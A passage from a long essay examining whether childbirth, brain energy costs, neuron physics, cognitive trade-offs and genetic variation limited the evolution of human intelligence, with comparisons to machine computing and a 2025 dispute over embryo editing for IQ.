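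*Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with Webb's team about chimpanzees. It compared the area of the newborn's head with the area of the birth canal's entrance in 29 primate species, and found that humans have the tightest fit of any ape, while chimpanzees have room to spare. Webb's team measured lower down, near the end of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. This bone can tilt during labour, which in women adds 1 to 2 cm to an opening of about 10 cm. Nobody knows how far it tilts in chimpanzees, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

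Some monkeys have a much tighter fit than humans do. By Torres-Tamayo and colleagues' measure, a newborn squirrel monkey's head has 1.92 times the area of the opening it has to pass through. The baby gets out face first, which presents a smaller area, and the mother's ligaments relax so much that her hip bones temporarily separate and the opening doubles in size. In baboons the same loosening enlarges the opening by 30%. The tight fit may still kill many infants, since 16% of those in one captive colony of squirrel monkeys were stillborn and 34% died within 100 days. But Japanese macaques also have a tight fit, and researchers who monitored 281 of them over 27 years found no deaths that they could link to birth.

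The University of Vienna's *New paper in Biological Reviews* reports that difficult births are also common in other mammals, particularly those with large and well-developed young. Some obstructed births evidently persist in many species when larger newborns survive better. Evolution has also produced ways for a head to pass through a pelvic opening that looks too small for it. Looser pelvic joints would probably be a greater disadvantage for humans than they are for squirrel monkeys, because our pelvis carries the weight of the whole upper body.

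### From the newborn brain to the adult brain

A human newborn's brain is at most 30% of its adult size, compared with 40–65% in the great apes. At the average adult volume of 1,330 ml given by Tattersall and colleagues, 30% is about 400 ml, nearly the size of an adult chimpanzee's brain. Anthropology News points out that the percentage is low because the adult human brain is so big, and that newborns' brains are large relative to the mother's body.

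Adult size is the newborn's size multiplied by growth after birth:

adult volume = newborn volume ÷ (newborn's share of adult volume)

If a newborn's 400 ml brain is 30% of its adult size, the adult brain will be about 1,330 ml. At 25% it would be 1,600 ml, and at 20% it would be 2,000 ml. The newborn's head would be the same size in all three cases and would not need a wider canal, so the birth canal sets no fixed maximum for the adult brain.

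Even if a larger adult brain required a proportionally larger brain at birth, the pelvis would need to widen by a smaller percentage than the brain grew, because volume increases with the cube of width. If newborn and adult brains were both 20% larger and kept the same shape, the newborn's head would be about 6% wider, or about 6 mm in a canal 10 cm across. That could matter a good deal when the fit is already tight, but the pelvis could conceivably widen by that much.

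Fossils suggest that human brains became larger more through wider heads at birth than through leaving a greater share of growth until afterwards. In *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern*, Frémondière, Thollon and colleagues (2022) simulated births using three fossil pelves of australopithecines, small-brained hominins that walked upright. Babies whose brains were as large a share of adult size as a newborn ape's would not have fitted, so australopithecines probably already did as large a share of their brain growth after birth as we do. If their newborns' brains were also 30% of adult size, an adult brain of 446 ml would have been about 134 ml at birth. The newborn brain has since tripled in volume and become about 44% wider, and the birth canal has had to accommodate it. The pelvis evidently did not remain the hard limit it was for australopithecines,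 although larger bodies surely helped.

Those proportions are hard to explain if growth after birth was an easy way to get a larger brain without a wider pelvis. Later hominins should then have used more of it, and the newborn's share should have fallen well below 30%. Either genes that enlarge the adult brain also tend to enlarge the newborn's, or more growth after birth has drawbacks that limited it. It has at least two. A fast-growing brain needs a great deal of energy, which has to come from milk or from food that others provide. An infant that stays helpless for longer may also delay the mother's next child. If a woman has a child every three and a half years for 20 years, and slower development stretches the gap to four, she would have 5 children on average instead of 5.7, a loss of one-eighth.

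Slow development can also favour intelligence. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, proposed that helpless babies need clever parents, that clever parents need large brains, and that large brains make babies more helpless. Haeusler similarly calls difficult births and long childhood learning a prerequisite for the evolution of human intelligence. On these accounts, the tight birth canal may have helped drive the growth of intelligence as well as limiting brain size. Both ideas are hard to test because no other species has developed these traits to the same degree.

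### A real cost but not a hard wall

The cliff-edge model weakens Yudkowsky's argument that people with unusually large heads show that human head size is not at a hard limit. If the average birth is 1.7 SD short of the edge, many babies with large heads will fit through the birth canal, but selection can still act against large heads because a few do not fit. People with large heads are evidence against a fixed maximum just above the average, but not against this kind of selection.

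The shrinkage that DeSilva and colleagues found is better evidence. The ice-age brains in their study were about 12% larger than modern ones, so unless more brain growth happened after birth then, women of our own species were delivering babies with larger brains than today's newborns have. Those women were also heavier, so their birth canals may have been wider, but the modern average for newborn brain size is not the largest that human childbirth allows.

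The premise is right that larger newborn heads led to more deaths of mothers and babies, and that reducing those deaths meant a weaker pelvic floor, perhaps less efficient walking, or a longer childhood. Such disadvantages can slow the evolution of larger brains or help to stop it, but only if the benefits of a larger brain are too small to outweigh them. The birth canal therefore cannot explain the human level of intelligence by itself. The explanation must also include how much extra ability a larger brain would have brought. If it would have brought very little, machines might face the same problem even without a birth canal.

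## Energy cost and efficiency of the brain

A large brain uses energy throughout a person's life, whereas a large head is dangerous mainly at birth. People who think physical constraints held human intelligence back usually cite both problems. Some also argue that the brain already does about as much thinking as its energy supply allows.

### What the brain uses

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and runs on about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the brain uses 20–25% of an adult's resting energy, compared with about 8% in other monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals.

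Most of this energy goes to fast electrical signals. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) reports that the slow chemical changes behind learning use only 4–11% as much energy as sending signals across synapses, the junctions between neurons. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) estimates that the brain would exceed its normal energy use if its neurons fired more than 3.1 times a second on average.

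The brain uses the largest share of the body's energy in childhood. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain burns from birth to adulthood. At its peak, a child's brain uses the equivalent of 66% of the body's resting energy and 43% of the child's daily energy needs. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* dates the peak to about age four or five, when the brain is nearly full-sized and its synapses are densest. Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains use the most glucose, which suggests that slow growth frees energy for the brain.

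If human brains were 50% larger and their energy use rose in proportion, an adult would need another 10 watts, or 200 kilocalories a day. That is 8% more food for a forager who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day (an illustrative round number). A child at the age of peak brain energy use would need about 22% more, which other people would have to provide. Across species, the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons but more slowly than its size. In primates, the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to brain size, so the proportional estimate is reasonable for humans.

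An extra 200 kilocalories a day could be fatal in a famine, though it might matter little in a good year. Hominins had already taken on a larger increase. If the brain's energy use is proportional to its volume, growth from the 446 ml of *Australopithecus afarensis* to today's 1,330 ml added about 270 kilocalories a day.

### Where the energy came from

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that hominins could fuel larger brains because their guts had shrunk. Humans use about as much energy at rest as other primates would at our size, so a larger brain seemed to require savings elsewhere. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and ours is small for a primate of our size. They estimated that our smaller gut saves nearly enough energy to supply the brain's extra needs. A small gut needs food that is easy to digest, and smarter foragers could have found more of it, which would have allowed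 guts to shrink further.

If this trade-off is general, animals with larger brains should have smaller guts. Several groups of fish and frogs fit the prediction. The elephantnose fish has a brain about three times as large as expected for its body size, and a smaller gut than similar carnivorous fish. Researchers found the same pattern across 30 species of frogs and toads, and in the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika. But Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) did not find it across primates and other mammals, the animals most relevant to human evolution, and found instead that mammals with larger brains carried less fat.

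Humans are also an exception to that second pattern, because we have both large brains and a lot of fat. Pontzer and colleagues (2016) compared the daily energy use of humans and great apes, adjusting for body mass. DeLong's *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* quotes a summary that describes humans as "a high-energy species" with more body fat than chimpanzees, gorillas or orangutans. If our ancestors increased their total energy use, they did not need to cut the gut's energy use to fuel the brain, although they may have done both. The fat would have been a reserve for times when food was too scarce to meet their higher energy needs.

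Cooking is one way to increase energy intake. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) argued that raw food provides so little energy per hour of feeding that an ape cannot support both a large body and a large brain. A hypothetical ape that gets 250 kilocalories an hour and can feed for eight hours takes in 2,000. Getting another 200 would require 48 more minutes of feeding, which it does not have. If cooking raised the yield to 350 an hour, the same eight hours would provide 2,800.

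The dates fit this explanation only partly. DeLong quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes people tending hearths and cooking at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, in Israel, about 750,000 years ago. That is close to the start of the second burst of brain growth in Gingerich's series, but the first burst began more than a million years earlier. Either people were cooking long before those hearths, or they met the energy demands of the earlier growth in some other way.

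Humans may simply have become better at getting food. *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, a 2021 paper in *Science*, found that humans meet their higher energy needs mainly by obtaining energy faster, and much less by saving it. Human foragers work harder and travel farther than other apes, and they get more calories in less time. This strategy is risky because a hard day's hunt can fail, and the paper argues that it became possible only when people shared food and divided up the work.

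### What growing brains imply

The energy available for the brain was therefore not fixed, which complicates Yudkowsky's argument that hominin brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient if extra ability had not substantially improved fitness. He compares their growth to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people may spend more on lighting in total when lamps become more efficient, because each unit of light costs less.

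Making some parts of a system more efficient does not always make a larger system worthwhile. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, every meal needs a bun and a hot dog. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. If buns took no work, the cook would save nine units, but a tenth hot dog would take ten, so the cook would still make only nine meals. Similarly, a brain with one part that scaled this badly would not grow just because its other parts became more efficient.

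A small model can separate better brains from cheaper food. Let *B* be the size of the brain, *e* its efficiency (ability per unit of brain) and *p* the fitness lost by feeding one more unit. Ability is then *e* × *B*. Suppose that the fitness gained from one more unit of ability falls as ability rises, in proportion to 1/(ability)^*σ*, where a larger *σ* means a faster fall. Growth stops when the gain from another unit of brain equals its cost:

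*e* × (*e* × *B*)^(−*σ*) = *p*, which gives *B* = *e*^((1 − *σ*)/*σ*) × *p*^(−1/*σ*)

| How fast returns fall | Brain size if efficiency doubles | Brain size if the cost of feeding it halves |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*σ* = 0.5) | 2 times | 4 times |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | no change | 2 times |
| Sharply (*σ* = 2) | 0.7 times | 1.4 times |

Yudkowsky's reasoning holds for gains in the brain's efficiency, which enlarge the brain only when returns fall slowly and shrink it when they fall sharply. But food that is easier to get enlarges the brain however quickly returns fall, so brain growth alone does not prove that returns were falling slowly.

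Food would have had to become much easier to get to explain the growth of the human brain, which has tripled in size since *Australopithecus afarensis*. If returns to brain size fall sharply and efficiency did not change, the reproductive burden of feeding each unit of brain would have had to drop to a ninth of its earlier level, and further if brains were also becoming more efficient. That would be a large drop for cooking and better hunting to produce, although nobody can measure how much an extra calorie increased the number of offspring two million years ago. A change that made ability more valuable, such as cleverer rivals, would have the same effect in the model as easier access to food and could account for some of the drop.

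Easier access to food was also partly a result of intelligence, or of shared knowledge, because hominins got more from their food by cooking and planning hunts. It therefore isn't a wholly separate explanation for brain growth. I think this leaves a weaker form of the inference, that extra ability was probably a large advantage while brains were growing. It does not follow that the advantage was still large when growth stopped, long before farming, or that a larger brain would be far more able. Yudkowsky himself says we can learn very little from the fossils about the size of the returns to intelligence. He adds that a brain 25% larger than average cannot automatically produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

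### Why neurons are hard to improve

Smaller or faster neurons might improve thinking without requiring as much extra food as a bigger brain, but both have problems, which the journalist Douglas Fox explains in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011).

Communication accounts for 80% of the energy that the human cortex uses. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but speeds up the signals by only about 40%, so speed rises roughly with the square root of width. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, its long axons become 26% longer. Their signals must then travel 26% faster to arrive as quickly as before, which means the axons must be 59% wider. Each long axon therefore uses about twice the energy (1.26 × 1.59). If there are also twice as many long axons, doubling the brain's volume quadruples the energy used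 by its long-distance wiring.

Real brains avoid most of this energy use by keeping connections local and dividing into specialized areas. But the missing connections seem to matter for intelligence. Fox describes research from 2009 in which people with more direct routes between brain areas had higher IQs, and a second study, of 29 people, in which those with more direct routes had better working memory.

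Shrinking neurons would shorten the axons that connect them, but small neurons are unreliable. Neurons produce their pulses with ion channels, protein valves that heat can jolt open or shut. Stiffer valves would resist the jolts but take more energy to open, so neurons use many loose valves, whose errors average out. A thin axon has too few valves for this to work. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that axons become too noisy to work at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

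This is good evidence of a limit on one component but much weaker evidence of a limit on brains, because evolution has got around such problems before. When brain mass doubles from one rodent species to another, the number of neurons rises by only about 60%, since the neurons get larger. Primate neurons barely grow as brains get larger, so the number roughly doubles. If primate brains scaled like rodent brains, one with as many neurons as ours would weigh 45 kg, so anyone who had studied only rodents could have concluded that a human brain was impossible.

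Fox also reports the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth's argument that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but the circuits they use for vision, smell, navigation and memory share the same basic arrangement. This may mean that evolution has already found the best design or, equally, that this arrangement is the easiest to build from neurons. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects each addition to the brain to bring less benefit than the last.

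### Cannell's case that the brain is near its best

Jacob Cannell, who works on neural networks and graphics chips, argues in the online essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be, given 10 watts (Cannell's figure for the brain's power), a way to stay cool and one lifetime of experience.

Even the brain's slowness fits this account. Computer chips switch about a million times as fast as neurons, but each switch uses energy, so a fixed amount of power can run a small network quickly or a huge one slowly. Cannell argues that the huge, slow network is more useful because it can remember more. The brain's storage also seems to match what a person has to learn. Cannell estimates that a long life contains about 10 billion moments, each with roughly 100,000 bits of visual detail, or 10^15 bits in total. About 2 × 10^14 synapses, at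 five bits each, could store that much.

If that match is not a coincidence, a larger brain would have little extra to store. But the estimate depends on very rough numbers, and a brain that remembers everything may not reason well about it. The limit also would not apply to a machine that can learn from more than one life. In the later essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell suggests that OpenAI's GPT-4 may have trained on the equivalent of 1,000 human lifetimes of data.

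Cannell also points out that primates, whales and elephants evolved big brains separately. Cannell's neuron counts for the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, are about 20 billion in humans, 6 billion in elephants and 37 billion in long-finned pilot whales. Whales and elephants have room for larger heads and no narrow pelvis shaped by upright walking. If their brains still levelled off at similar numbers of neurons, something more general than childbirth may have limited neuron counts in all three groups.

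But these counts differ sixfold, and three lineages are a small sample. The pilot whale has nearly twice as many of these neurons as we do but does not build things, so a plateau in neuron number does not imply a plateau in intelligence. Elephants and whales also have large, widely spaced neurons, which slow their signals, so their stopping point may reflect a worse design than ours. And an animal that lives by grazing or catching squid may gain few offspring from more cognitive ability, even if that ability required little extra energy.

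### Two ways of counting waste

In a 2021 passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. His reason is that neurons have to pump thousands of ions back out after every pulse.

The standard for comparison is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. The limit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. *Energetics of the brain and AI* puts the energy of one signal crossing one synapse at about 10^−14 joules. How wasteful that is depends on how much computation the synapse performs with that energy.

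| What one synaptic signal counts as | Least energy | Brain's use compared with the least |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^−21 J | 3.4 million times |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally, at the Landauer limit | 5 × 10^−20 J | about 200,000 times |
| The same multiplication with noisy analogue signals, by Cannell's estimate | 10^−15 J | about 10 times |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million lies between the top two rows. Cannell uses the bottom row, reasoning that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, as an artificial neural network does, and needs about 100,000 charged particles to do this accurately in a noisy medium. Cannell then adds the energy lost along the brain's wiring, which by the same reasoning could take up to a watt by itself.

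Estimates of how far the brain's energy use exceeds the Landauer limit vary widely with what is counted. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) finds that one pulse of a cortical neuron uses enough energy for nearly 8 billion operations at the limit, though one pulse reaches thousands of synapses. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) estimate that a neuron uses 10 million to over a billion times the limit per bit, a gap they call "disturbing" because other evidence suggests that the brain uses energy sparingly. The speculative *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at only 1.26 times the limit, because it counts 128 bits for every operation. Counting one bit instead would raise the figure to about 160.

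An April 2023 rebuttal, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that no law of physics requires the analogue signals or lossy wires in Cannell's estimate. A machine could multiply digitally, and information can travel any distance without using energy, as it would on a hard drive drifting through space. Cannell replied that the claim was only about conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed to say so more carefully.

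Even in that form, the estimate for wiring looks wrong. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the outcome of a debate that Cannell helped to fund. One participant calculated that 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules of heat per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), well below Cannell's lower bound of about 10. A real bound would apply to coaxial cable too, even though the cable is too rigid to wire a brain. The debate left the organizer, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, much more sceptical of it.

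Yudkowsky is right that physics allows computation far more efficient than the brain's, and Cannell may be right that much of that improvement is out of reach for any machine people will build soon. Neither calculation measures how much useful thought the brain gets from its energy. A brain could use almost the minimum energy for each multiplication and still do a thousand times more multiplications than a problem needs. Cannell excludes the reasoning methods people learn from his analysis, and grants that the brain is probably very inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

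### Efficient but small

Even if Cannell is right that no machine can ever do more computing per watt than a brain, the brain runs on only 10 watts, and a machine could use far more. One of Cannell's critics pointed out, by analogy, that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet plane, but the jet is faster and carries hundreds of people.

Cannell thinks that, with the right software, the graphics chips of the time could run a brain-sized network on about a kilowatt of power, 100 times what the brain uses. A 100-megawatt data centre could then run 100,000 such networks. They would not add up to one mind 100,000 times as able as a person, since many copies of an ordinary thinker might never match one exceptional thinker. But scarce energy would not limit the machine in the way it limits a forager's brain.

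Cannell calculates that an artificial brain as efficient as ours, running 1,000 times as fast, would need about 10 kilowatts. It would use the same energy per thought as a person but do a year of human thinking in under nine hours. No animal could eat enough to power such a brain or sweat enough to cool it, but an office building already uses more than 10 kilowatts of electricity. Cannell accepts that machines could go far beyond human ability and mainly disputes how suddenly they would do so.

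## Why more intelligence may not have paid: trade-offs and genetic variation

Difficult births and the brain's need for food may help explain the size of the average human brain, but they don't explain why so few people are brilliant. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4. At that correlation, people 3 SD above average in ability have brains only about 1.2 SD larger than average. The difference is roughly 150 ml, which uses roughly 45 extra kilocalories a day. More than a tenth of people have brains at least that large, but only 1 in 740 is at least 3 SD above average in ability.

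Most of what sets the most able people apart therefore doesn't require an unusually large skull or extra food. If it also led to more offspring, selection should have made it common. Either it had some other disadvantage, or selection was too weak or too slow to spread it.

### Too much attention, too much memory

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that the costs of greater intelligence lie within the mind. Improving one mental function tends to damage another, and some functions work worse beyond a certain point. EarthSky quotes Hills on driving, which takes attention but goes badly if the driver stays focused on a shiny billboard.

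The mathematics of attention resembles that of picking berries. A picker strips a bush quickly at first, then slowly as it empties, and takes *T* seconds to reach the next one. If *F*(*t*) is the harvest after *t* seconds, the average rate is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*). The rate is highest if the picker leaves when the bush's current yield has dropped to that average:

*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*)

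Hills and Hertwig chose *T* = 5 and *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) as an illustration. With these values, the best time to leave is after about 2.9 seconds, and someone who stays for ten seconds gathers 36% less per second. A drug that prolongs attention should therefore help people who leave too early and hinder those who already leave at the right time.

Experiments with stimulants partly fit this prediction. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues (2009) found that amphetamine helped weaker performers at a word-association task and hindered stronger ones. Some of this pattern could be an illusion, because people who score unusually well in one session tend to score lower in the next whatever they have taken, and people near the top of a test have little room to improve.

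Later studies found small benefits on standard tests but worse performance on a harder problem. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in healthy adults and found average gains of about 0.2 SD from methylphenidate (Ritalin), 0.1 SD from modafinil and none from amphetamine. Bowman and colleagues (2023) asked 40 adults to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, people worked longer but chose less valuable sets, and those who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug.

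Hills and Hertwig therefore seem right that stimulants don't make already capable people more capable. But the optimum in the berry model is how long to persist at a bush, not a maximum of intelligence. A more intelligent picker would judge each bush better, and might leave sooner.

Their evidence on memory is thinner. It includes Shereshevskii, a man whose memory seemed limitless but who had trouble recognizing faces because every change of expression confused him. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, points the other way with John von Neumann, who had an extraordinary memory and was still one of the great abstract thinkers of the century. A colleague once asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and he recited the book for ten or fifteen minutes, until the colleague stopped him.

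People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and this is better evidence than the cases of two remarkable men. If there were a simple trade-off between memory and reasoning, people who scored well on one would tend to score poorly on the other. Trade-offs could still exist underneath, just as rich people tend to have both bigger houses and bigger cars even though they can't spend the same money twice. But the scores suggest that people differ more in their total mental resources than in how they divide them. Hills's conclusion that there will probably never be a "supermind" goes well beyond this evidence.

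Being much cleverer than one's peers might also have been a social handicap. Some readers of the economist David Friedman's blog argued that people more than about two standard deviations apart in intelligence struggle to understand each other, so a genius in a small band might have ended up alone and childless. In *Comments on my Previous Post*, Friedman replies that this could slow the rise of intelligence but not cap it. If the average IQ is 100 and people at 115 have the most children, the average will rise, and once it reaches 115, people at 130 will have the advantage. This argument holds as long as the penalty depends only on the distance from one's neighbours and extra ability keeps bringing extra offspring.

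### Algernon's law

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) stated a general rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man temporarily brilliant. The reasoning is that a simple mutation that made people much cleverer without harming them would already have spread, so any simple change still available must do some harm.

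This depends on how often the mutation occurs. A given letter of human DNA changes about once in 80 million copies passed from parent to child. In a breeding population of 10,000, a common estimate for our ancestors, each letter would change about once in 4,000 generations. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading, so the average wait for one that succeeded would be about 67,000 generations, or 1.7 million years. Algernon's law is therefore much more reliable for improvements that many different mutations could produce than for those that need one particular change.

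Bostrom and Sandberg give three reasons why we might not have already evolved an improvement, and each is also an exception to Algernon's law. One is that conditions have changed. Food is now plentiful, and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads. Mental demands have changed too. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and someone absorbed in a task might not have noticed a predator. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that a brain with more capacity for abstract symbols might be better today, even if it had less for smell or navigation. They are warier of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy, and its other functions may matter as much as ever.

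Another answer is that people want things that selection does not favour. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children, but hardly anyone takes this as a reason to want a lower IQ. (It is also poor evidence about the past, as Friedman points out, because our ancestors had neither reliable contraception nor enough wealth to raise large families easily.)

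Even where the benefits and drawbacks of higher intelligence balance, a modest gain in ability may reduce fitness very little. Fitness changes little near its peak, so if 1 SD of extra ability reduced a person's expected number of offspring by 1%, 2 SD would reduce it by about 4% and 3 SD by about 9%. Many parents would accept a 1% reduction for a cleverer child. But the hidden drawback could also be something people would hate. "Doogie" mice, which researchers engineered to have better memories, turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

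Selection may also have been unable to make humans more intelligent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix. Humans might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection cannot gradually remove it. Similarly, a different brain structure might make us more intelligent, but selection could not reach it if every intermediate form made us less intelligent. Other improvements need parts that bodies cannot make, such as silicon chips. Some improvements may still be spreading. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population, which at 25 years each is 230,000 years.

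These exceptions are so broad that someone can argue that almost any improvement fits one. Algernon's law is therefore more useful as a warning to look for side effects than as proof that people can't be made more intelligent.

### Why people still differ

Among people who grew up in good conditions, more than half of the variation in test scores is probably genetic, according to Hsu. The genetic share can be much smaller where many children are poor or badly schooled. This genetic variation persists even though selection should gradually remove harmful variants and spread helpful ones until everyone is alike.

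One reason a helpful variant could be far from universal, even with no side effects, is that selection on each variant is extremely weak, even when selection on intelligence is strong. Suppose that 15 extra IQ points raised fitness by 5%. A variant that added 0.1 IQ points would then raise fitness by only about 0.03%. It would take about 13,000 generations, or 330,000 years, to spread from 10% of the population's gene copies to 90%, which is roughly as long as our species has existed.

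Harmful mutations constantly arise and keep people different, which is how Grace explained the width of the human range. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and estimated that roughly 10,000 variants affect intelligence, with the rarer version usually the harmful one. That fits a steady supply of slightly harmful mutations, but the evidence was weak because the signal was about 40 variants per standard deviation of ability, against background noise of 50 to 100.

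Variation can also persist because a variant helps in some conditions and harms in others. The ε4 variant of the apolipoprotein E gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause anaemia, so selection keeps the variant wherever malaria is common. A variant that slightly lowered intelligence but protected against infection could persist in the same way.

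The mixture matters to anyone who hopes to raise intelligence by changing genes. Repairing a harmful mutation or finishing the spread of a helpful variant should have few drawbacks. But removing a variant that protects against disease could do more harm than good, especially in an epidemic.

*How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by a co-founder of a gene-editing company, argues that such trade-offs are uncommon. It reports that most pairs of diseases have genetic correlations between 0 and 5%, mostly positive, so editing against one disease would usually reduce the risk of others very slightly. These figures support the claim only indirectly, because they are for diseases rather than intelligence. They also come from people with modern food and medicine, so a variant that was dangerous in a famine might now look harmless.

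### Adding up the helpful variants

If the variants simply add up, nobody has come close to having the best combination. Suppose *N* variants affect ability, each copy of the helpful version adds the same amount *a*, and half the gene copies in the population are the helpful version. Everyone has two copies at each place, so the average person has *N* helpful copies out of a possible 2*N*. The best possible person has *N* more than that. If the variants are independent, the standard deviation of ability is *a*√(*N*/2), so the best genotype lies this far above the average:

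*N* × *a* / (*a*√(*N*/2)) = √(2*N*) standard deviations

For 10,000 variants that is 141 SD. Hsu gets about 100 SD from the rougher formula √*N*, which ignores how common each variant is. The distance depends heavily on this frequency. If a share *p* of the gene copies are already the helpful version, the distance is √(2*N*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

| Share of gene copies that are helpful | Distance from the average to the best genotype, for 10,000 variants |
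|---|---|
| 50% | 141 SD |
| 80% | 71 SD |
| 90% | 47 SD |
| 99% | 14 SD |

Hsu elsewhere uses an example in which the harmful versions have a frequency of 10%. An average person carries 1,000 of them and someone 3 SD above average carries about 900, so a person with none would be about 30 SD above average, not 100. (The table gives 47 SD for the same frequency because it counts two gene copies at each place and the example counts one.)

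Ordinary reproduction would never produce the best genotype by luck. If half the copies in the population are helpful, the chance that all 20,000 of a child's copies are helpful is below 1 in 10^6,020. Von Neumann, whom Hsu places at perhaps 6 SD above average, would have had only about 600 more helpful variants than an ordinary person.

Breeders have moved other traits far beyond their natural range by selecting from existing variation. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content, the maize strains with the most and least oil differed by 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, chickens bred for meat weigh about 40 standard deviations more than their wild ancestors.

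These results show that a population can contain the genetic variants needed to produce individuals unlike any that have ever lived. They are less useful for predicting how far intelligence could go. Breeders can discard the animals and plants that turn out badly in every generation, which would be monstrous to do with children, and chickens bred for meat are unhealthy. Thinking also probably depends on more parts working together than storing oil in a kernel does.

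### Why 141 SD is not an IQ of 2,215

An IQ score is a person's rank among other people, converted into a number so that the scores form a bell curve. About one person in a billion is 6 SD above the average, so only about eight people alive would be at that level. At 15 points per SD, the calculation's 141 SD would convert to an IQ of 2,215, but nobody can say which problems someone at even 20 SD could solve, because there is no group of people at that level to set the standard.

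Genetic effects may not keep adding up either. Hsu argues that they add fairly well among living people because the rarer version of each variant is uncommon enough that two that interact seldom occur in the same person. That rarity also makes interactions hard to detect. But if the rare versions are mostly harmful, the best genotype would consist of the common ones. Many pairs of these have long functioned together, though no human has ever had the whole set.

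The way the effects of genetic variants combine makes little difference with a few variants but a very large one with hundreds. The first two rules in this table come from a reply to *How to Make Superbabies*, and the third adds a plateau. All three start from an IQ of 100, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| How the variants combine | IQ with 5 variants | "IQ" with 500 variants |
|---|---|---|
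| Each adds 1 point | 105 | 600 |
| Each multiplies the score by 1.01 | 105.1 | 14,477 |
| Each adds less than the one before, levelling off at 160 | 104.8 | 160 |

No test of living people could reliably tell these rules apart at five variants. The great distance to the best genotype is therefore compatible with intelligence levelling off just above that of the most intelligent people.

Intelligence could plateau, or even decline, as a person carries more of the variants that seem to raise it. Suppose 100 variants each raise the level of some brain chemical, the average person has seven of them, and the ideal number is 15. Each variant would look helpful in a study of the population, but someone with all 100 would have far too much of the chemical and might be seriously ill.

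### The 2025 dispute over gene editing

*How to Make Superbabies* estimated that 500 edits to an embryo would raise its IQ by about 50 points. Choosing the best of 500 unedited embryos would gain about 12 points. A statistician at a drug company replied on LessWrong that the editing estimate was probably much too high.

Part of the objection was that a variant can be more common among people with high scores without affecting their brains. For example, it might be more common in families that live in newer houses, where children are exposed to less lead paint. The statistician guessed that about two-thirds of the measured effects were not causal, which would leave less than 17 of the 50 points.

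Another problem is that researchers choose the variants with the largest measured effects, and some of those look large only by chance, so the true effects are smaller on average. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the estimates towards zero. The two sides disagreed about whether the essay's model had shrunk them enough, and the critic later admitted misunderstanding part of the method.

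The essay's defenders said the estimate already allowed for variants that act through the family's environment, which they put at about 18% of the effect. After fixing some errors, they raised the estimate for 500 edits to about 85 points. They also pointed to Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player about 7 SD above average in height, whose height seems to come from the combined effect of a great many ordinary variants. This is some evidence that effects can keep adding up well outside the usual range, but it comes from one man's height and may not apply to intelligence.

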